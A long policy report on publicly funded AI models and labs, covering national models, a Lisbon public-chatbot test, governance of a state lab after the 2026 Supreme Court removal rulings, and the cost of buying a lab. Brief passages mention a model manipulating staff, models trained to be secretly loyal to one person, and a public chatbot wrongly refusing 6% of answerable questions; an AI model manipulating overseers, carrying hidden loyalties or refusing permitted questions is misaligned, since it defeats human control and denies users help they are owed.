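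Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a large model called Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They did not set up a company or an agency to own it. Public funds paid for most of the work, and the developers published the model's weights, its training code and details of its training data. The data covers more than 1,000 languages and excludes websites whose owners had objected to AI training.

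In the developers' tests of general language ability, the larger version of Apertus scored about as well as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released more than a year earlier. This was a respectable result for a fully open model, but the leading labs' models were already well ahead, and those labs have released several generations since. Anyone can download Apertus. Swisscom, a telecoms company in which the Swiss state holds a majority, runs it for business customers, and a non-profit called the Public AI Inference Utility offers it free to the general public.

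Other European teams have had less computing power. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list separate models for French, Finnish, Italian, Norwegian and Swedish, mostly trained on public supercomputers. They argue that these projects split the available machines among too many teams for any of them to build a frontier model. The European Union now funds OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions with over 10 million hours of chip time on four large public computers. Tan and colleagues support the project but call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable" compared with the best open models from companies.

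Spain's Alia is closer to a public option. It is developed by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public consortium of the Spanish government, the Catalan government and a local university. The Spanish government funds Alia and planned to use it first in a chatbot for the tax agency and in a tool to help doctors detect heart failure earlier. The largest version, released in January 2025, has 40 billion parameters and covers Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician as well as other European languages. It was a base model, pretrained but not post-trained, so it could continue a piece of text but needed further tuning before it could serve the public as an assistant.

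AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023. These were small. For later versions, it instead took open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba and trained them further on South-East Asian languages. The government announced S$70 million for the wider language-model programme in December 2023. People can download the models or try them through AI Singapore's website.

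AI Singapore reported that the August 2025 version of its model beat every other open model with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests that covers languages such as Filipino, Thai and Vietnamese and includes questions about local culture. AI Singapore helped to design the tests, and they do not measure the programming or research skills for which people pay the leading labs. Even so, a state that mainly wants good service in its own languages probably gets more for its money by adapting an existing model, as long as companies keep releasing their models' weights.

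The Technology Innovation Institute, part of Abu Dhabi's government research council, develops the Falcon models. Sitaraman and Parek class these as a public option because they are publicly owned and aimed at Arabic speakers, whom the market may neglect. But they also use the United Arab Emirates as an example of state-corporation fusion, and warn that this approach makes it hard to tell public benefit from private gain. Members of the country's royal families invest in AI projects while also heading government agencies.

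In May 2023 a Falcon model with 40 billion parameters topped a widely used ranking of open models. Meta's Llama 2 overtook it about two months later. The institute released a version with 180 billion parameters that September, trained on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. The licence for this version required companies to get permission before offering it as a hosted service. Later generations, up to 2025, had at most 34 billion parameters. Falcon's history suggests that a rich state can fund a leading open model but may not keep the lead for long.

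The table compares the five models. Reliable figures on how many people use them are scarce.

| Model | Developer | Main funder | Who runs it for users | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis-Science-1 | Arcee AI, a private company, with US national laboratories | Not announced | Laboratories and others, on their own machines | None before release |
| Apertus | Two federal universities and a public computing centre | The Swiss state | Swisscom, a non-profit, and anyone who downloads it | About level with a Meta model from the previous year |
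| Alia | A public supercomputing consortium | The Spanish state | Public bodies in pilot projects, and anyone who downloads it | Limited, since the first large release was a base model |
| SEA-LION | A national programme based at a university | The Singaporean state | AI Singapore, and anyone who downloads it | Strong on regional languages, in tests its developer helped to design |
| Falcon | A government research institute | The government of Abu Dhabi | A state-backed company, and anyone who downloads it | Briefly led the open models in 2023 |

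### A small public chatbot against a commercial one

A public model doesn't have to match the leading labs' models if its task is narrow enough. In March 2026, Branco and colleagues at the University of Lisbon published a test of this idea. Working with the state agency responsible for the gov.pt portal, they built their own version of its chatbot and compared it with the commercial one.

Their chatbot first checks whether a question is about public services. If so, it searches about 2,300 pages copied from the portal, picks up to three relevant documents and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, and the commercial chatbot uses it too. The language model was Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with extra training in Portuguese. The researchers compressed it so it needed only about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

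The researchers wrote 146 short questions and a longer, more conversational version of each. Most had an answer on the portal, but a few were trick questions, such as how to claim back the cost of a tarot reading. Another AI model scored each response from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. A separate test used 61 requests that a public chatbot should decline, such as telling a dirty joke or diagnosing depression.

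| System | Short questions | Longer questions | Unsuitable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| Commercial gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B without retrieval | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The two leading systems performed about equally well. Retrieval made a large difference, so a government that wants a better chatbot should probably start by keeping its web pages accurate. The public system wrongly classified 6% of the questions it should have answered as off-topic and refused to answer them.

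The scoring may have favoured the public system. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which the Gervásio 70B systems in the comparison were made, and such a judge may prefer answers that resemble its own. Human judges would have been better. The scores also measure only how closely an answer matched the reference, and a citizen might care more about whether the answer was easy to follow.

Speed was a weakness. The researchers ran two copies of the 70-billion-parameter model on a machine with ten Nvidia L40 chips. With 100 people using it at once, 95% of 100-token replies (a short paragraph) were ready within 30 seconds, and with 500 people, within 89 seconds. The 8-billion-parameter model took 1.5 seconds with 100 people and 15 seconds with 500, but its answers were much worse.

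Branco and colleagues conclude that the costs are "comfortably within reach" of government agencies, but give no figure. At perhaps $8,000 each, the ten chips would cost about $80,000, not counting the rest of the machine, electricity or staff. An agency could afford that, though a busy national service would need many more chips.

The experiment is good evidence that a public body can run a chatbot for a defined task without a commercial supplier. The state would still need foreign companies for chips and new models, but nobody abroad could switch off its existing service.

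### Why a download is not a service

The Lisbon team had to add a search system, a website, a filter for unsuitable questions and a rack of chips before citizens could use its model. Tan, Vincent and colleagues argue more generally, in a paper subtitled *If open source is to win, it must go public*, that open weights alone are "inert" for most people. This is because large AI models are expensive to run, whereas ordinary open-source software costs almost nothing to run.

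Open models have been compared to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a guide. The guides are the companies that can afford to run the models. In this comparison, the models are still a public good, but those companies decide who benefits from them.

Running the service also helps a developer improve it. OpenAI can see where ChatGPT fails and use this to train the next version. The developers of an open model see much less, because other organisations run it and seldom share what they learn. A public lab that only released weights would have the same problem. A lab that ran its own service could learn from its users, but it would then hold many private conversations between citizens and a state body.

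Safety is another reason to run a service rather than only release a model's weights. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because many are research projects whose developers cannot pay for continued testing and monitoring. The operator of a service can correct a filter for all its users at once, but a developer cannot correct copies of the weights that other people already have.

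Download figures suggest that publicly minded models have fewer users than commercial ones. In January 2026, developers downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about 6 million times a month from the main public website for models, and the non-profit OLMo 3 7B about 170,000 times. These figures are rough measures of use, since one company's software may download the same model repeatedly. CLAP, a model that links sound and language, is one exception, with 14 million monthly downloads. The non-profit LAION developed it with the help of public supercomputers.

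The Public AI Inference Utility collects donated computing power in several countries and uses it to run public models, including Switzerland's Apertus, for anyone who wants to try them. This gives Apertus a free public service that its developers did not have to build. But donors can withdraw their machines, and a sudden rise in use would increase donors' costs, so the service is less secure than one with its own budget. Researchers in the United States have a more specialised service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets them study the inner workings of open models on shared machines.

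One objection to public hosting is that companies already host open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that companies can change their terms. Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code programming tool in April 2026, and Meta has reportedly moved towards closed models. This is a good argument for public funding of new open models but a weaker one for public hosting, because when one company stops running a model with a permissive licence, another can usually take over. Public hosting is most useful for models with too few users to attract a company, and for services that handle data the state must protect.

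Tan also has a stake in the argument, since he works with Public AI. But he and his colleagues would accept universities, non-profits and public utilities as hosts instead of governments, as long as these hosts answered to the public.

### An Airbus for AI

None of the national projects above has the money to train a frontier model alone. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, August 2025) puts the cost of training a leading model at $2 billion. It says a country could spend $30 million on a public model, or $500 million on a data centre, without seriously challenging the American and Chinese leaders. It also prices chip time at about $1.50 an hour. At that rate, OpenEuroLLM's 10 million hours would be worth about $15 million.

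They propose that middle-sized powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan, Spain and Switzerland combine their existing projects in a "Public AI Company". (Brandon Jackson, one of the proposers, is also behind the British AI Corporation.) Each country would contribute a public laboratory, a private company such as France's Mistral, or a partnership. The company would pretrain models, share computers and experts, and sell the models through a single interface. Members would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines operate planes that Airbus builds.

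Airbus is an encouraging precedent. In the 1960s, Europe's aircraft makers were too small to compete with the leading American manufacturers. France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, pooled their efforts and supported the company until its planes could compete. It is now the world's largest aircraft manufacturer.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the joint company start with a product built from existing open models rather than with a $2 billion model. Ten people could build this first product in three months, using about $150,000 of chip time. Two laboratories would be enough to start, and four would be better than 20. If people used the product, governments would have a reason to invest more.

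Finding users may be harder than building the product. By the proposal's own figures, ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Mistral's Le Chat had less than 4% even in France. Shortly before the release of Apertus, Tan and colleagues complained that publicly funded models "are not actually being used", and it is not clear that Apertus is an exception. Governments could promise to buy the company's models for their own services, and the Portuguese experiment suggests that quite modest models would be good enough for some of these. Such purchases would provide a steady income, though probably not enough to pay for frontier training.

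The partners would also have to agree on who does what. Airbus gave France the avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail, so each government had jobs at home to defend. Tan and colleagues oppose permanent national quotas because political bargaining could make the company inefficient. They cite Gaia-X, a European cloud computing project that suffered from infighting, as a warning. But a government without a fixed share may have trouble persuading its voters to pay.

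An AI consortium would also have less time to negotiate. Airbus's first aircraft entered service about five years after the French and German governments agreed to build it, and airlines kept buying it for decades. AI models become outdated much faster, so a consortium that needed a year to settle its budget might finish a model that was already behind its competitors. Tan and colleagues want managers to make commercial decisions without seeking political approval, which would help. However, governments that had contributed hundreds of millions would expect some say in how the company spent the money.

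A foreign company could also buy a private member of the consortium, just as the American chipmaker AMD bought Finland's Silo AI, which had developed its models with the help of public supercomputers. Governments would therefore need a veto over such sales, perhaps through golden shares. Tan and colleagues also recommend clear milestones and a plan to close the company if it misses them. Governments might find it hard to close the company once it employed people in every member country.

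## Who would control a public lab, and what could restrain them?

A lab that belongs to one country avoids the disputes that can arise within a consortium, but it gives that country's government a great deal of power over what the models do. The lab's legal form affects how directly officials can use that power.

An executive agency has the shortest chain of command, because the president can give its head an order and replace them the same day. In a government corporation, the president has to work through a board. In a contractor-run laboratory, officials choose the work but do not manage the scientists. In a public benefit corporation, officials have only the power that comes with the state's shares, unless a law gives them more.

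For most of the last century, Congress also limited a president's control over commissions by giving their members fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason. Congress can no longer rely on these rules to protect a public AI lab from presidential control.

### What remains of protection from dismissal

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces U.S. consumer protection and competition law. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump accused them of none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's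 Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits on removal.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who can answer to voters for its use only if he can remove the people who exercise it for him. The commission exercises such power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for penalties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

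A public AI lab might do none of these things. If it only trained models and answered requests, its lawyers could argue that its directors hold no executive power. The opinion offers some support for this argument, since it accepts that Congress can create offices without such power and mentions Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts as bodies with federal charters. But the government does not own those bodies or choose their leaders, so the comparison is weak, and it would be weaker if the lab also licensed its competitors' models.

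The court made one exception on the same day. In *Trump v. Cook* it upheld, by five votes to four, a law that protects the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the Federal Reserve's resemblance to the First and Second Banks of the United States, and that other bodies may need a similar precedent from the country's early years. An AI lab has no obvious precedent, although the First Bank was roughly like a PBC in which the state holds a minority stake, because the government owned part of the bank but its directors answered only to private shareholders. Jones Day (2026) reports that the opinion bars Congress from giving the Federal Reserve regulatory powers remote from monetary policy, so Congress probably could not use the exception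 by making the Federal Reserve the AI regulator.

Protection against removal is valuable where it still exists. Before removing a Federal Reserve governor, the president must tell her the charges and let her answer them, and a court can keep her in office while she sues. Lisa Cook was still a governor ten months after the president tried to remove her.

Congress could also slow a president down by requiring a minimum number of members to be present (a quorum), or a supermajority vote, before a board can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. A statute could require five of a lab's seven directors to approve the release of a new model, and count empty seats as votes against. If the president dismissed three directors who opposed a release, the remaining four could not approve it. The president would ordinarily have to wait for the Senate to confirm replacements, because the main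 law on temporary appointments, which covers the heads of most agencies, does not cover the boards of government corporations. The rule should apply only to dangerous steps, since the Tennessee Valley Authority's loss of its quorum in 2025 shows how dismissals can stop a board from doing ordinary business.

The ruling did not settle whether a president can also dismiss the less senior officials whom agency heads appoint, and it may affect civil-service protections. The ruling does not apply to employees of a contractor or a PBC, because they are outside the executive branch. Anyone who wants to protect scientists from the White House therefore has more reason to favor a contractor-run laboratory than they did before June 2026.

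### Money, inspectors, records and staff

Congress can refuse to fund an agency or a national laboratory, or attach conditions to the money. This power is strong, but Congress usually uses it once a year, and the president can veto a restriction. The power is weaker against a government corporation funded by its customers' payments.

Inspectors general work inside agencies and many government corporations. They can read internal files and question staff, so they are well placed to notice when someone removes a safeguard. But the president can dismiss many of them. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. GAO is better protected from dismissal because it answers to Congress, but it can only report what it finds.

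The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies and government corporations. It generally does not cover the internal files of a contractor or a private company. Legal forms that limit the president's control over a lab therefore tend to limit public access to its records too. Agencies are supposed to reply within 20 working days but often take much longer. They can also withhold classified information and trade secrets, which would include much of what an AI lab's critics would want to see.

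Courts can suspend an unlawful order within days, but only if someone with standing to challenge it knows about it and sues. In 2013 lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law, and the Supreme Court rejected their case because they could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

The lab's own staff will often be the first to know of a danger. American law protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

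She also wants the lab to have a formal process for resolving technical disagreements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, has one. When an employee objects, three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review the objection, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a representative to speak for employees who want to remain anonymous. Such a process would be more useful than a complaints mailbox, but nobody has tested whether American whistleblower law protects people who use such channels.

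Secrecy weakens open-records requests and lawsuits by outsiders the most. Employees who talk to journalists also risk prosecution, since disclosing classified information can be a crime. They can still report concerns to an inspector general or the right congressional committee. Congress still controls funding, but few members see the details of a secret programme, and the rest have to trust them. Secrecy hinders inspectors with security clearances the least, so oversight of a classified lab would depend heavily on officials whom the president can often dismiss.

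### What Anthropic could refuse

Private labs can turn the government down, a protection that a state lab may lack. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a lab can lose by doing so.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The contract banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the bans.

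In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Other developers accepted this standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and the company believed that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

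On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to force it to comply.

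Amodei refused. On 27 February the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, though she agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

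The Pentagon won the other case, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a divided panel that weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it.

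Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to one that supplies a critical system and keeps control over its lawful military uses. This is a serious argument because nobody elected Amodei. But it depends on the law already setting the right limits, and Anthropic complained that legislators had not anticipated these uses.

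Anthropic's refusal also did little to prevent the uses it objected to. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns. One lab's right to refuse protects the public only if the other labs also refuse or their models aren't good enough for the task. A law against those uses would protect the public better, since it would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

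### Three orders a public lab might receive

A public lab's own government could make similar demands. The table gives rough estimates of how long senior officials would need to overcome a refusal by the lab's managers. The estimates assume that no statute forbids the order and that the government corporation has the voting rule for releases suggested above.

| Form | Who decides | Remove a safeguard for surveillance | Release a model the scientists want to delay | Make the chatbot favour the government |
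|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Its head | Hours or days | Days | Hours |
| Government corporation | The board | Weeks or months | Months | Weeks or months |
| Contractor-run laboratory | The operator, within the department's instructions | Weeks | Weeks or months | Weeks |
| PBC with the state as majority owner | The board, which the state elects | Days or weeks | Days or weeks | Days or weeks |

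Suppose a president orders the lab to remove a safeguard that stops its model from compiling files on citizens. At an agency, the head decides and can order engineers to switch off a filter within hours, though retraining the model might take days. Most civil servants outside the intelligence agencies have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, but the government's lawyers would probably tell them the order was lawful. They could alert an inspector general or a congressional committee the same day, but neither could suspend the order.

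The directors of a government corporation could refuse a use the president wanted, and the president would have to replace them or find a chief executive willing to ignore them. If the corporation's statute banned the use, the president would need a new law, which is a firmer limit than anything in Anthropic's contract. A contractor running a national laboratory could also refuse and explain its reasons to Congress. But if the government owned the model's weights, it could give them to another contractor or to an intelligence agency. At a PBC, the state could use its majority to replace the directors, often without waiting for a shareholders' meeting. Other investors could sue, but that would take months. Only a PBC whose directors do not depend on the state for their seats would keep Anthropic's power to refuse.

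Suppose tests suggest a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The lab's scientists want three more months to fix it, but the president has promised to release it before an election. Courts would be little help in delaying the release, because releasing a risky model is usually legal.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff halt a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the request, and the lab would keep that person away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. The staff might have an hour to justify the halt to internal reviewers. If the threat looked credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production. At later checkpoints, such as before the lab starts using a model internally, the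 scientists would have to present evidence that the model was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree before work continued.

She published this plan nine months before *Slaughter*, and it does not account for that ruling, under which the president could dismiss the directors who voted for a delay. If a government corporation counted empty seats as votes against release, dismissals would only lengthen the delay. At an agency, the president could install an acting head who would approve the release. A contractor could stop its own work at once and lose little profit, but the department could cut its funding, lower its grades or hire someone else. The directors of a PBC could put safety before profit, but a state with a majority stake could replace them.

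In all four forms, the scientists' strongest leverage is probably a threat to resign together, like the one OpenAI's staff made in 2023. A short chain of command helps when the president is more cautious than the lab. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would let the president halt training at any time, and an agency would probably obey faster than a company.

The third demand is the easiest for outsiders to detect. A minister wants the public chatbot to praise the government's record and play down the opposition's. Engineers could do this in minutes by changing the hidden instructions that the model receives with each request. But journalists could ask the chatbot the same questions about each party and publish the differences that evening. Regular public tests would catch all but subtle changes.

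At an agency, the head would decide, and staff could complain to Congress or GAO. Congress has long barred agencies from spending money on propaganda it has not authorised. In September 2005, GAO found that the education department had broken this rule by secretly paying a commentator to promote its school policy. A newspaper had exposed the payments about nine months earlier, and a similar delay could push a finding past an election. The rule might not apply to a corporation that received no money from Congress, but its users could sue under the First Amendment if the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A contractor or a PBC could refuse and publish the request, but officials could then replace its managers.

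In Britain, if a minister wants to spend money in a way that the department's top official considers improper or wasteful, the official can demand a written order. The department normally publishes the order and sends it to the state auditor. A public lab could use the same procedure for changes to its chatbot's political answers. Ministers would still get their way on lawful changes, but they would have to sign their names to them. The procedure would be less useful against secret surveillance, because officials could withhold the written order on national security grounds.

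### One lab or several

Any failure of these checks would matter much more if the public lab had no competitors. Some people want the United States to combine its leading labs into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the arguments for and against this.

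The main safety argument for a single project is that companies in a race have reason to neglect safety. A single project would have no Western rival, although its own teams might compete with one another. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, adds that one project could set the same danger thresholds for all its work and pause without worrying that a less careful company would profit. Forethought replies that regulation could reduce the race without a merger, and that competition can improve safety because labs look for flaws in each other's systems and publish research to appear responsible.

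The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. If the United States used all its AI chips for one project, it might gain a larger lead and use the extra time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might combine its own labs in response, and a US government that had justified the merger as necessary to win a race would find it hard to tell voters that it was slowing down.

A single project might be more secure because spies would have fewer systems to attack and the government could give it the best protection available. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to protect their models from powerful states without government help. However, a single project would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, its many employees and buildings would give spies more ways in. The government could instead help several companies protect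 themselves.

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. If nobody else had comparable models, customers would have no alternative supplier, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. Someone inside the project could train its models to be secretly loyal to one person. The president would have only one lab to supervise, so the project would probably become closer to the White House than any of several companies could be. Forethought worries that this would make a coup easier.

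The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could ban it from political lobbying. But a government could abandon these policies later, whereas competing labs have a selfish reason to keep watching one another. Forethought concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is.

One project would also be a single point of failure. If it chose a training method with a hidden flaw, no independent lab would be working on an alternative. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reducing this risk by having separate teams pursue different approaches to safety, but the teams would all answer to the same leadership.

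Her plan has seven safety features. The first three are the reporting channels, the rules for pausing and the board described above. The fourth is an internal audit service, with a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe. The fifth is monitoring foreign AI programmes and preparing for emergencies such as a stolen model or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The last two are research on verifying international agreements and limits on how much AI systems may do to develop their successors. Most of these would improve any lab, public or private. But the project would run nearly all of them itself, so they would offer little protection if the people in charge were the problem. The case for keeping several labs is strongest in that situation, because an independent lab can raise the alarm even when the board and the president agree.

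### Who inspects the state's own lab?

A state that owned an AI lab would also be its regulator. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest from 1954, when it became responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and licensing reactors. Critics accused it of putting promotion first, and in the early 1970s some of its own experts publicly doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress passed a law to break it up. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor licensing, while a separate agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons.

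After the break-up, the new commission regulated power companies, but the government's weapons factories largely continued to be overseen by the department that ran them. In 1989 federal agents raided one of these factories, the Rocky Flats plutonium plant in Colorado, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had created a safety board for these sites in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject. An AI law that created a strict regulator for private labs but exempted the public one would repeat this mistake.

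A PBC or a government corporation could follow the same rules as private labs. An agency is harder to regulate, since disputes between two parts of the executive branch usually go to the White House. The department that inspects a contractor-run laboratory also wants its results, so the inspectors should come from another department.

Since *Slaughter*, a president who commands a public lab can probably also dismiss the people who regulate it. Separating the regulator from the lab would still be worthwhile, because the inspectors would have their own staff and records and would answer to different congressional committees. A president who wanted to ignore a warning would have to overrule them and leave evidence of doing so.

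Congress may now have to choose between an inspector who can give orders and one whom the president cannot dismiss. The president would almost certainly control a regulator that could halt a training run. But the court distinguished executive power from investigating and gathering information on behalf of Congress. If an inspectorate could enter data centres, test models and report to Congress, but not give orders, its leaders would have a better chance of staying protected from dismissal.

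Congress could create both. GAO would be a sensible place for the inspectorate, though it would need to hire people who understood frontier models. Congress could also fund each new generation of models separately, and only after reading the inspectors' report. The president could not get around this check by dismissing anyone, but it would be slow, and a self-funding corporation could avoid it unless its statute prevented that.

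## What would it cost to buy, staff and run a public lab?

A government can acquire a lab by taking over an existing company, or build one by hiring its own researchers and starting with a modest service. Buying a leading lab at today's prices would cost trillions of dollars. A public chatbot that ran someone else's open-weight model might cost less than a billion dollars a year.

### The price of an existing lab

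Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The US government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development, so buying the whole company would have taken nearly nine years of that spending (1,750 ÷ 200 = 8.75). In early December, after the price had risen to about $120 a share, the company was worth nearly $2.2 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). Buying it at that valuation would take about 11 years of federal research and development spending. OpenAI's latest target valuation is $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), so buying it as well would take about six more years of spending.

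Congress would borrow the money to pay for a lab rather than take it from the research budget. At 4% interest, $2.2 trillion of new debt would cost $88 billion a year, nearly twice the annualised revenue that Fortune reported for Anthropic in June. The government would own a valuable asset in return, but investors value Anthropic so highly because they expect large profits. A public owner that cut prices or gave the service away would destroy much of that value.

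The rescue of General Motors in 2009 was far cheaper. The government bought its majority stake for nearly $50 billion, less than a fortieth of Anthropic's current price. It paid so little because the old company had filed for bankruptcy on 1 June. Within six weeks a new company backed by the government bought General Motors' best assets, and the old shareholders were left with almost nothing. The Treasury still lost about a fifth of its money, and a loss of the same proportion on Anthropic's price would be $440 billion.

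Buying a tenth of Anthropic would cost about eight times as much as the government has invested in company stakes since January 2025. Those investments total $26.5 billion across 29 deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*.

### Purchase, compulsion, rescue or tax

The government has four main ways to become an owner, and each raises a different legal doubt.

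| Route | Likely price, using Anthropic as the example | Main legal doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed purchase | About $2.2 trillion, plus any premium the sellers demand | Whether Congress has authorised the deal and the money |
| Compulsory taking | About $2.2 trillion | Whether any current law allows it |
| Rescue in bankruptcy | Perhaps tens of billions, plus continuing losses | Whether the agency that lends the money may demand ownership |
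| Tax paid in shares | Nothing, for half the company | Whether the tax is really a taking without compensation |

*The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) explains that almost no statute expressly lets an agency acquire shares. The Trump administration has relied instead on broad wording in laws about grants, contracts and foreign takeovers. Harrell expected few lawsuits, because a company that has agreed to a deal rarely challenges it. But Intel's shareholders then sued the company's board and the government, according to the Financial Times' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*.

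In *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, Press (2026) thinks the Pentagon's purchases of shares in its suppliers are probably unlawful. He adds that rivals could challenge a contract if the agency that awarded it also owned part of the winner. A department that bought its AI from a lab it partly owned would face this problem with every contract it gave that lab. The defence bill that the Senate passed this year would give one Pentagon office clear authority to buy shares, with limits on amounts and industries.

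A purchase also needs willing sellers, including Anthropic's founders, whose special share can outvote all the others.

Forcing a sale would remove the need for the founders' consent but would save little money. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, which normally means the market price. The president would also need a statute authorizing the seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without one. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Press notes that Congress let that power lapse in 1953 and repealed it in 2009. The Act's most used power lets the government have its orders filled first. The Institute for Law & AI explains that, for an AI company, this means the government gets earlier access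 to the same product as everyone else.

Judges would have to put a price on things that nobody trades, such as the founders' share. A 10% disagreement about the value of the whole company would amount to $220 billion. Taking only the model's weights might be cheaper, but companies regard their trade secrets as property too. xAI sued over a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, calling the law an uncompensated taking. Lawfare reports that in March a federal court declined to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secrets. xAI has appealed, and an order to hand over its weights would give it a much stronger case.

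A lab that runs out of money costs less to buy, but buying it still raises legal questions. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion and demanded almost 80% of its shares in return. A judge held in 2015 that the demand was illegal, but awarded the shareholders nothing because their shares would have been worthless without the loan. Two years later an appeals court threw out the shareholders' claim because it belonged to the company. Congress could avoid a similar dispute by deciding in advance who may lend to a failing lab and what they may ask for in exchange.

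It probably has time to do so. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, more than it had planned, but it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). If it can spend all of that, the money would last almost three years at this rate.

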